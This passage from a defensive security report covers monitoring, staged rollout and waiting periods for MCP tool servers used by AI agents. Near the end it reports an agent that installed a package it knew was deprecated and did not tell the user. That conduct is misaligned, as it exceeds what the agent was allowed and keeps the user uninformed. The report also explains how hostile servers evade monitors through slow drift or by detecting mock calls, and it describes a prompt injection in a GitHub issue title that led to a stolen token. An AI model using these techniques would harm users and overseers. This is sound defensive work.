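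Chen and colleagues also repeated recorded calls to 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Replies from seven of the 59 tools changed even though the server's version stayed pinned. These changes were probably ordinary, so a monitor that flagged them would have raised a false alarm for about one tool in eight. Repeating calls is only practical for tools that read data, because repeating a call to a tool that sends email would send the email again.

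Whatever the method, the monitor must be able to identify the server that a baseline belongs to. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that an attacker could otherwise substitute another server and have the monitor learn its behaviour as normal. Definition pins have the same problem when a client stores them under the name a server reports for itself.

### MCPShield: a model scores the drift

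Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, combine checks at three stages of a server's use:

1. **Before the first real call**, a language model writes trial calls with invented arguments and judges whether the replies fit the tool descriptions. If too many don't, MCPShield rejects the server.
2. **During each call**, the server runs in a confined environment with a list of permitted files and network addresses. MCPShield blocks anything outside the list, records the rest and asks the model whether it looks suspicious.
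3. **After several calls**, the model compares recent behaviour with a baseline and scores the drift from 1 to 5. By default the baseline is the first five calls, a check follows every three calls, and the threshold for rejecting the server is 4.

The model has to explain its drift score using a fixed list of eleven signals. Two are changes in the tool descriptions and the number of tools that the server advertises. Six are actions: contacting a new domain, connecting to a new IP address, writing a file, starting a program, reading a sensitive file and requesting an API key. The other three are a shift in the output, a jump in errors and instructions hidden in the output. The prompt specifies that change alone isn't malicious, and that a high score requires a conflict with the tool's description or a risky side effect.

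The researchers tested this on 16 variations of an attack in which a server switched to hostile tools at a random point, for instance between its fifth and fifteenth calls. Each run had at most 15 calls. Without a defence, every attack succeeded. The table shows the percentage of attacks MCPShield stopped with each of six models, and how often it wrongly rejected a harmless server. The percentages for each stage don't always add up exactly to the total.

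| Model | Before use | During calls | Drift score | Total stopped | Harmless servers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.0% | 35.0% | 1.4% | 91.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.6% | 54.2% | 26.7% | 95.5% | 3.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 2.4% | 58.3% | 17.9% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.8% | 46.3% | 17.5% | 97.5% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 22.4% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 83.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.8% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 92.2% | 29.4% |

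On average, the system caught about 90% of attacks, most of them in the confined environment. The drift score caught about 18% of all attacks, nearly two-thirds of those that the first two stages had missed.

The figures in the first column are somewhat doubtful, because these servers were supposed to behave well before real use and there should have been little to find. With Qwen3, the first stage rejected 23.8% of the drifting servers and 29.4% of the harmless ones, so its successes there may be false alarms. Kimi K2 shows the same pattern at lower rates. GPT-4o mini's 55% needs another explanation, and the trial calls themselves may have triggered some of the switches.

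MCPShield also labels its trial calls as mock calls, so a hostile server that reads the label can act harmlessly until the real calls begin. One of the researchers' own test servers, built for a different attack, performs file operations and makes outside connections only on calls without the label.

With the default five-call baseline, the drift check would have counted some of the hostile behaviour as normal, because Deadbugz's tool definitions changed after the third call. A longer baseline makes this worse, and a shorter one gives the model less to compare. Comparing tool definitions with the approved copy from the first call onward avoids the problem.

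Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that run on the user's side. MCPShield could examine a remote server's replies, but it couldn't confine the server or see what the server did. The researchers leave better support for remote servers to future work.

### What the operating system can show

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares what an application's logs and the operating system each reveal. The researchers edited the source code of 31 real MCP servers by hand to imitate a compromised package, for example by making a server read credentials and quietly write them to a log. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, then used the servers, with each session in its own container and with fake credentials. The researchers also attacked the agent through files, web pages, stored memory and the user's own prompts, for a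 total of 4,047 sessions.

For each session, the researchers kept application evidence (the tool list, the user's prompt and the transcript of the agent's work) and kernel evidence (a record of system calls, about 3,500 events per session). They trained detectors on one or both kinds of evidence and tested them on families of attack missing from the training data.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen hostile session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The results cover all the attack routes, not just MCP servers.

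| Detector | Application evidence | Kernel evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a model built from decision trees | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model trained further on this task | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

All three detectors did better with kernel evidence than with application evidence, and two did best with both. The gap was widest for attacks that stole credentials through log files. When training included that kind of attack, the detectors averaged 0.586 on application evidence and 0.976 on kernel evidence, because the transcript showed neither the credentials being read nor the log being written. Application evidence worked better for detecting instructions planted in reference documents, which change what the model writes and leave little trace in the system calls.

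Kernel evidence can't reveal code that hasn't run, so a dormant hostile server looks almost the same as a harmless one. The main scores count a session as hostile only if the attack visibly took effect. When the researchers instead counted every session that contained tampered material, including those where the agent never touched it, XGBoost's score on kernel evidence fell from 0.750 to 0.580.

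### Why the scanner missed most of the attacks

King and colleagues also ran Cisco's MCP Scanner on the sessions with tampered servers. It flagged 15.9% of the hostile sessions and 16.3% of the others. Detectors trained on the researchers' data did far better, but in this test they had already seen similar attacks in training.

| Detector | Evidence | Hostile sessions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
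| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Tool list | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, given examples | Both | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| TabPFN | Both | 91.7% | 4.0% |
| XGBoost | Both | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | Kernel | 98.1% | 2.6% |

The scanner read only the tool list, which 52 of the 82 hostile edits left unchanged. In the other 30, it looked for fixed phrases from published attacks, but the researchers had worded their instructions differently. It would also have missed postmark-mcp, whose hostile update did not change the tool list.

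The comparison is a little unfair to Cisco, because the low figure reflects only how well its scanner works on tool lists. The researchers turned off the scanner's language model and gave it no source code. When Kan and colleagues paired the same scanner with a model that read the code, the combination caught 98.3% of hostile versions as long as the code was readable. The 16.3% also includes sessions in which a tampered server was present but its hostile code never took effect, and a warning about such a server is useful.

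Ordinary server-monitoring rules failed in the opposite way. When the researchers applied the default rules of Falco, a widely used monitoring program, at least one rule fired in every session, hostile or not. Falco's rules are written for web servers, where starting a shell or writing a hidden temporary file is unusual, but coding agents routinely do both.

### Slow changes and ordinary-looking theft

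An attacker who knows that a monitor compares a server's behaviour with its recent past can evade it by changing the behaviour gradually. Suppose a server reports prices and inflates them by a further 1% on each call, and the monitor raises an alarm at a 10% difference. If the monitor compares each price with the average of the previous ten, the gap stays at about 5.6% and the alarm never sounds, though the price has doubled after 70 calls. If it compares each price with a fixed baseline from before the change, the alarm sounds on the tenth call. As in behavioural diffing, the drawback is that honest changes also keep showing up as differences.

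Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who makes changes slowly enough could stay under SHIELD's threshold, but they haven't yet measured how slow that is. Their gradual attack succeeded 77.1% of the time without SHIELD and 40.5% with it.

Theft that uses a server's normal actions is harder to catch. In the kernel study, typical hostile and harmless sessions looked almost the same, with a median of seven programs started and eleven outside addresses contacted in both. The clear differences were in the most extreme sessions.

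The postmark-mcp theft would have looked normal to the client and the operating system. SHIELD would have missed it too, because it examines only replies. Only a monitor that could read the request to Postmark would have detected the extra recipient.

### What the logs give away

A log detailed enough to catch this theft contains a copy of everyone's email. The MCP traffic that Sohail decrypted contained terminal commands, database queries and file paths. A central store of such records is an attractive target for attackers, and employees may reasonably object to it.

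Removing sensitive details makes detection worse, but not useless. King and colleagues replaced most outside addresses and temporary file paths in the system-call summaries with placeholders and retrained the Llama detector. Its score fell from 0.922 to 0.759. Some of that drop may come from the lab setup, since the simulated thefts used reserved test addresses that a model could learn to recognise. XGBoost used only counts and similar measures, without addresses or paths, and still scored 0.850 with both kinds of evidence.

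A company could reasonably store counts, hashes of tool definitions and a list of destinations for a long time, and keep full contents only for a few days or only for servers that can send data to strangers. It needs to remove secrets before writing the log, because agents often copy them into tool calls.

### Alarms that come after the data has gone

Most of these methods detect a theft only after it has happened. The kernel detectors score a session after it has ended. MCPShield checks for drift every three calls, so a server that turns hostile just after one check can act on several calls before the next, and postmark-mcp needed only one call to leak an email.

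A monitor can prevent harm only if it can intercept what the server does before the harm occurs. SHIELD can stop a false result because it holds the reply before the model reads it. MCPShield's confined environment can stop a connection to a forbidden address because the server must first request the connection from the system. Neither can recall a message that a server has already sent through a permitted service, so monitoring can only limit how long that kind of theft lasts. An alarm on the first day would still have prevented the theft of about a week of mail from postmark-mcp users.

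### What an alarm should trigger

The response should depend on how good the evidence is. If a tool definition has changed, the client can withhold that tool until someone approves it, which costs little when the change is harmless. If a server contacts an unfamiliar address, pausing it and asking its owner is reasonable. A server that reads a private key and then contacts a stranger justifies the full response, and the order matters:

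1. **Stop the server and anything it started.** Deleting it from the client's configuration may leave a running copy alive. For a remote server, block its address and disconnect it in the client.
2. **Save the evidence.** Fogel advises keeping the client's logs before any clean-up, and checking when tool definitions changed and what the agent did afterwards.
3. **Replace every credential within the server's reach.** This includes the keys of other MCP servers in the client's configuration file. Do it from a clean machine, and revoke the old credentials as well as issuing new ones. With a remote server, revoke its access at the service that granted it.
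4. **Look for what the server left behind.** The fake cryptocurrency servers installed a program that altered copied wallet addresses and ran separately from the server. After the February 2026 campaign, The Hacker News passed on advice to check package lists, lock files and release workflows for unexpected changes. Reinstalling the machine is often quicker than being sure.
5. **Check how the credentials were used.** The logs of the email, code and cloud services show what an attacker did with them, and whom the company needs to warn.
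6. **Approve the server again from scratch**, or go back to a version that someone has examined.

Stopping the malware comes before unplugging the network or revoking tokens, because either step could cause some malware to destroy the user's files. The February malware contained a routine that would erase the user's home folder if it lost access to GitHub and npm, though its makers had switched the routine off. Suspending the whole machine avoids this risk and preserves the evidence.

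Giving each server its own account makes the third step much easier. If ten servers share one key, people will hesitate to revoke it over an alarm that may be false, and the thief keeps access while they decide.

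## How much harm does staged rollout prevent?

Replacing stolen keys is much easier when a hostile update has reached ten machines instead of two thousand. A company can limit an update's reach with a staged rollout or a waiting period. In a staged rollout, it gives the new version to a small group first, checks for problems, and widens the group only if it finds none. With a waiting period, it installs a release only after it has been public for a set time, such as three days, and relies mostly on outsiders to find problems before then.

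### An update that reached everyone at once

Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* describes an update released without stages. cPGuard is a security program for Linux web hosting servers, not an MCP server. On 2 November 2026, an attacker uploaded fake versions to the update storage of its maker, OPSShield, within five minutes. Over at least the next 70 minutes, about 2,950 customer servers installed the fake update and ran it as root, the account with full control of the machine. It collected password hashes, SSH keys and cloud storage keys, and left a hidden shell. cPGuard checks for updates at intervals, so servers that were offline during that window didn't install the fake update.

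If a customer with 100 servers had updated five first, they would probably have lost only the keys on those five. A rollout run by OPSShield might not have helped, because the attacker held the key to the update storage and might have been able to change any stage settings kept there. Customers are therefore safer if they control the stages themselves.

### The steps of a staged rollout

Palantir's *Ramped rollouts* describes the simplest form of staged rollout, where a fleet of machines upgrades gradually over a set window, giving people time to notice a fault. But a hostile update is usually designed to look as if it works, so each step should depend on a condition as well as elapsed time. The shares and amounts below are only examples.

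| Step | Who gets the new version | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test accounts with decoy data | 200 calls to every tool that can send data out, with no unexplained recipient or address and no use of a decoy key |
| 2 | 5% of users, chosen for their limited access | A week of normal work with no unexplained alarm |
| 3 | 25% of users | The same |
| 4 | Everyone | The old version stays ready for a month |

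Even a few test accounts can reveal a hostile update. No legitimate program has a reason to use a fake cloud key, so a login with one is almost never a false alarm. A company also knows every address its test accounts should be emailing, which it can't know for its real customers. The email service's log should therefore have exposed the copy to giftshop.club after the first test message sent through postmark-mcp.

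Elapsed time alone is a poor condition for expanding a rollout. If nobody in the small group sends mail over a long weekend, three days without an alert are no evidence that a mail server's update is safe. The company should also confirm that its monitors were running. Administrators often volunteer to go first, but they should get the update last because their accounts have the most access.

To roll back an update, a company needs its own stored copies of the old package, the package's dependencies and the lock file. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package from npm, so a company that relied on the registry couldn't have reinstalled the clean version 1.0.15. Rolling back also doesn't recover anything already stolen.

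### Local servers behind a gateway

If every employee's client starts its own copy of a server through npx, the company has no single place from which to stage an update. A gateway can provide one. The company runs the old and new versions in separate containers on its own machine, each with its full dependency tree pinned, and clients connect to the gateway. The gateway looks up the user's group and passes each request to that group's version. Moving a group forward or back then takes one change to the table that maps groups to versions.

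The current revision of MCP makes this easier because no session ties a client to one running server. But a client may still have a cached tool list from the other version, so the gateway should send a change notice whenever it moves a group and give the list a short lifetime in case the client misses the notice.

Servers that work on files on the user's machine are harder to move behind a gateway. For these, the company can send each group a client configuration that pins a different release.

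Users can't stage updates to a remote server, because its operator switches everyone at once and a gateway can't send their calls to the old code. The operator could run a staged rollout itself, but that helps only against honest mistakes, because a hostile operator can see which account each call comes from and behave well towards the test accounts.

### A simple model

Suppose a company has N installations of a server and gives an update to a share f of them for T hours. Each installation that runs a hostile version has a small, constant chance r per hour of raising an alarm that someone acts on. During a short interval Δt, one installation stays quiet with probability 1 − rΔt. Multiplying this over fN installations and T/Δt intervals gives the chance that the attack passes the stage unseen:

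```
(1 − rΔt)^(fNT/Δt)  →  exp(−r f N T)   as Δt shrinks to zero
```

Suppose a company has 2,000 installations and gives the update to 5% of them, or 100, for 72 hours. Suppose also that there is one alarm per 2,000 installation-hours on average, a detection rate of 0.0005. Then r f N T is 3.6, and the attack goes undetected during those 72 hours with probability exp(−3.6), or 2.7%. The first 100 installations always receive the hostile version and the other 1,900 receive it 2.7% of the time, so an average of about 152 installations receive it instead of 2,000.

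| Detection rate r | Chance that the attack passes the stage | Average number of installations that receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.7% | 152 |
| 0.00005 | 70% | 1,426 |
| 0.000005 | 96% | 1,933 |
| 0 | 100% | 2,000 |

In the last row, the rollout prevents no harm, because everyone still gets the hostile version, just three days later. How much harm a rollout prevents therefore depends on how well the company monitors it, and adding stages without monitoring them mostly delays the harm.

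In this model, the benefit of a staged rollout depends on the kind of harm. With a constant r, the alarm comes after 2,000 installation-hours on average, however the company divides them. This takes one hour if all 2,000 installations run the update and 20 hours if 100 do. For harm that builds up with use, such as copied email, a small first stage therefore doesn't reduce the average loss before the alarm. It helps a lot when the theft happens once per machine, as when malware takes the SSH keys at launch. A small first stage also limits exposure after the alarm. If the company needs eight hours to remove the update, 100 installations add 800 installation-hours of exposure, compared with 16,000 for all 2,000.

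The weakest assumption is that each installation is an independent chance of detection. Often the company's monitors either can detect a theft on any installation or can't detect it on any of them. If there is a 30% chance that they can't, the attack gets through the stage undetected in about 32% of cases with the numbers above, and doubling the stage to six days lowers this by only two percentage points. A better monitor would help more than the extra days.

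Timers also make the model less accurate. The credential stealer of February 2026 delayed its second part by 48 to 96 hours. If the delays were spread evenly over that range, a 72-hour stage would contain an average of only six hours of that part's activity per machine, and the stealer would pass the stage 74% of the time. A one-week stage would contain an average of 96 hours, and the stealer would pass less than 1% of the time. Against a timer, a longer stage is therefore much better than a larger group, although the formula treats them as equivalent.

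Small companies gain little from staging their own rollouts. With 20 installations and a first group of two, the same attack passes the 72-hour stage 93% of the time. These companies need to rely on others to detect attacks, and a waiting period gives others time to do so.

### How long malicious releases stay public

A waiting period works if someone finds and removes a hostile release before the wait ends. For popular packages this usually takes hours.

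| Hostile release | Time public | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and others, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Packages with over 2 billion downloads a week in total |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16, September 2025 | Up to 8 days | 1,643 downloads of all its versions |
| Cline CLI 2.3.0, February 2026 | About 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads |
| axios, March 2026 | Under 3 hours | A package with over 100 million downloads a week |
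| AsyncAPI specs 6.11.2, July 2026 | 2 hours 48 minutes | A library with 2.66 million downloads a week |

According to The Hacker News, someone used a stolen npm token to publish a version of Cline CLI, an AI coding assistant, that also installed OpenClaw. The attacker appears to have obtained the token by planting an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue, which an AI agent with too many permissions read while sorting new issues. The release did little damage because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the release didn't start it. But the attacker could have used the same token to deliver a credential stealer to everyone who downloaded the release during the eight hours it was available.

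Automated installers download new releases faster than people can react. Microsoft observed the first download of the stable AsyncAPI release 19 minutes after publication, and recommends npm's waiting-period setting. Google was helping victims of the axios attack in 13 countries, although the malicious versions were available for less than three hours. After the attack on LiteLLM in March 2026, Willison relayed a count of 46,996 downloads of the two bad releases. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% had no version limit that would have excluded those releases.

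*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing npm and PyPI packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

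Some attacks are much harder to find than others, as in the example of monitors that can't see a theft. If every attack had the same chance of discovery each hour, a median of 3.1 hours would leave only about one release in 200 online after a day, but as many as five of the 41 lasted that long.

Well-documented attacks are the ones that people noticed, so Santos-Grueiro examined 4,229 malicious versions of npm packages that had at least three clean versions a month or more before the attack, and recorded how soon a public advisory appeared.

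| Wait | Reconstructed releases kept out | Larger set with an advisory by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 of 41 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 of 41 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 of 41 | 90% |

Advisories are often published after a release has been removed, so the last column understates the protection. But the 1,654 packages in this set came from only 33 incidents, mostly worms that hit many packages at once and attracted attention. A hostile update to a single obscure MCP server could easily go unnoticed for longer.

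A short wait before updating might not have prevented the postmark-mcp theft. The package would not have qualified for the larger set, because its clean versions were only two days old. The hostile version, 1.0.16, came out on 17 September, and the package was gone by 25 September. A three-day wait would have ended on 20 September, with the hostile version still available, and a seven-day wait would have ended on 24 September, perhaps a day before the package disappeared. How well a wait works depends on how many people install or scan the package in the meantime, and for a little-used server that may be almost nobody.

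### Which tools can enforce a wait?

Most of the main package installers have added a waiting period since September 2025. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) surveys them, and JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* lists the defaults for the JavaScript tools.

| Tool | Setting | Wait if the user sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| npm 11.10 and later | `min-release-age`, in days | None |
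| pnpm 11 and later | `minimumReleaseAge`, in minutes | One day, loosely applied |
| Yarn 4, recent versions | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | One day |
| uv 0.9.17 and later | `exclude-newer`, as a date or a length of time | None |
| pip 26.1 and later | `--uploaded-prior-to`, as a date or a length of time | None |

pnpm's default is weaker than it looks. If no old enough version satisfies the request, pnpm installs a younger one. Since version 11.1.3, a user who sets the wait explicitly, even to the same one day, gets a strict rule with no such exception.

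For MCP, the most important settings are the ones that launchers apply. Willison found that uvx follows the environment variable `UV_EXCLUDE_NEWER`, though the example uses a fixed date that somebody has to move forward. With a duration such as `P7D` (seven days), the cutoff moves forward automatically. pipx's *Dependency cooldown* documents a `--cooldown 7` option that also covers packages pipx runs without installing permanently. npx is part of npm and reads npm's settings, but a company should test that its version enforces the wait when it launches a server.

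A waiting period is less reliable for servers that come straight from a Git repository, because a Git commit has only the date that its author's machine gave it, while a registry records when it received a release. Nesbitt points out that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, uses the commit date for one kind of component, so a release published yesterday from a commit made 100 days ago would pass a seven-day wait.

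Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular repositories over the ten months after Dependabot added optional waiting periods for updates. Only 135, about 9%, adopted one. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a program that checks configuration files. Among the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days, and zizmor, one such program, warns about anything shorter by default. So people mostly accept the value a tool suggests, and the choice of default probably protects more users than advice does.

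Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing an ordinary update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases this partly on a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, in most of which a wait could have filtered out the bad release. It also says that a wait does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. That is too pessimistic about compromised build systems. The malicious AsyncAPI releases came through the project's own release workflows and were still removed within hours. The benefit of waiting depends on how quickly someone finds the malicious code, however it got in.

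Dependabot's default doesn't apply to most local MCP servers. Dependabot reads the dependency files in a software project, and a server started from an `npx` line in a client's configuration usually has no such file on the user's side.

A wait also combines well with a check on how the package was published. pnpm has an optional policy, `no-downgrade`, that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release had, for example if the new release lacks an attestation. Santos-Grueiro found that this policy flags all five of the reconstructed releases that a one-day wait would have let through. But only 17.5% of the attacked packages in the larger set had published such evidence before, and attackers could have avoided the flag on 15 of the 17 releases the policy catches by adding evidence. The policy also blocks harmless updates, and it stopped 7.6% of recently updated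 packages from installing.

### Holding a release until a person approves it

npm now also lets maintainers put a pause before publication. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that staged publishing was generally available. Despite the name, this isn't a staged rollout. The finished package goes into a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. npm requires the second factor only for approval, so automated builds can still submit packages.

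The important setting is on the publishing side, where a project can limit its trusted publisher to submitting releases, so that the release workflow can't publish them by itself (InfoQ, 2026). This would probably have stopped the AsyncAPI attacker, who controlled the workflow through a bot's account. It would also have stopped the dforge-mcp release, unless the intruder had the maintainer's second factor. The TanStack case is less clear, because the attack ran when a maintainer merged an ordinary change, and a maintainer expecting a release might have approved it.

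Approval doesn't require a minimum delay, and maintainers can still publish directly while other versions wait in the queue. It also doesn't protect against an owner like phanpak, who would approve the hostile version. Since version 11.5.0, pnpm's `no-downgrade` policy has ranked an approved release above any other kind, so users can enable it to require approval for packages that have used it before.

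### Do those who wait depend on others being hit first?

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that waiting works only because people who never configured a wait act as unpaid testers, who install the bad release, get hacked and raise the alarm. Running a single command outside the configured project also bypasses the protection. Paterson instead wants an upload queue at the registry, where every release waits between publication and distribution while scanners examine it and volunteers try it. Debian, a Linux distribution, has long done something similar, holding new packages for 2 to 10 days before they move into its "testing" collection.

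On the forum Lobsters, quad, in *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, raised much the same complaint. A commenter replied that security companies find these attacks with scanners, because a discovery is good publicity, and that no victim is necessary. The model can include this by adding a rate s at which scanners find the attack without any installation:

```
exp(−(r f N + s) T)
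```

If everybody waits, f is zero and only exp(−sT) remains, which is still small after three days if scanners are good. They often were in the incidents covered so far. Koi's scanner flagged postmark-mcp, and PyPI quarantined the June worm's first batch within half an hour, faster than most victims would notice a theft. So the reply is mostly right for code that scanners can read.

The case for waiting is less convincing for hidden code and for attacks that show only in real use. Live network traffic exposed the compromise of tj-actions/changed-files, but only because someone was running it. If everyone waited seven days, attacks like that one would be discovered later. Attackers could also time malicious code to activate slightly after the common waiting period, though scanners would have had that whole period to read it.

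Another commenter, in a Lobsters thread about Paterson's essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, compares waiting to a gradual rollout in which users choose their own group. The comparison is fair, and a bank and a hobbyist can reasonably choose different groups, but many people who go first never chose to. Paterson's queue is the better design for MCP because it would protect someone who pasted an `npx -y` line into a configuration file and has never heard of waiting periods. Until the large registries build such a queue, a company loses nothing by waiting.

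### What does a late fix cost?

The other objection is that staged rollout also delays security fixes. Willison, who recommends waiting, concedes that attackers can exploit the unpatched flaws during the delay.

Most update tools allow exceptions to the waiting period. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait when the installed version has a known flaw. Bundler, for Ruby, lets users set the wait to zero days for a single command. An exception should depend on a public advisory, not the release notes, because an attacker can also write "urgent security fix" in the notes. People who have already installed a hostile release need an exception too, since a strict wait would delay the clean replacement.

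*Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that the median time from an npm package's first release with a flaw to the public advisory was about 71 months. Compared with that, a three-day delay in updating adds trivial exposure to a flaw that nobody has announced. Once an advisory is out, however, attackers can read it and compare the old code with the new, so the first days after the announcement are much more dangerous than an average day before it.

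For ordinary updates, most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first day. In Santos-Grueiro's larger set, 76% of the malicious versions had an advisory within a day. The next six days added seven percentage points, and the following 23 days added another seven. The harm from missing fixes and features presumably grows steadily with each day. A wait of one to three days therefore looks best for popular packages. A week makes more sense for a little-used MCP server, because fewer people are checking it for problems and a late feature seldom matters.

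A server that nobody updates is a bigger risk than one that updates a few days late. When Corelight froze one of its community servers from a lock file, Help Net Security reports, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those were security-sensitive. Freezing did keep the packages unchanged across all 457 times that Corelight's five frozen servers started in two weeks. To deal with ageing packages, Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if one turns up. This way, fixes can go out quickly while other updates wait. Even an urgent fix can spend an hour on the test accounts first.

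How much harm staged rollout prevents depends on somebody publishing fixes. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that the security company Glow Labs found agents installing old Anthropic reference servers whose repository is archived. Four of the flaws it found there are high-severity. One, in a server that controls a web browser, lets an attacker run any command on the machine through a planted instruction. npm has counted more than 17.3 million downloads of these deprecated packages since July 2025.

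In 98% of the sessions that Glow Labs examined, the agent seems to have taken the package name from its training data. Glow Labs looked only at sessions involving a deprecated server, so this figure doesn't show how common the problem is. In one session, the agent looked the package up, read that it was deprecated and installed it anyway without telling the user.

All releases of those servers are old enough to pass any waiting period. An exception for security fixes wouldn't help either, because the flaws have no entries in the public vulnerability catalogue and no fixed version exists. Glow Labs advises companies to search their MCP configurations for these packages, switch to the service owner's own server where there is one, and check for deprecation before approving a server.
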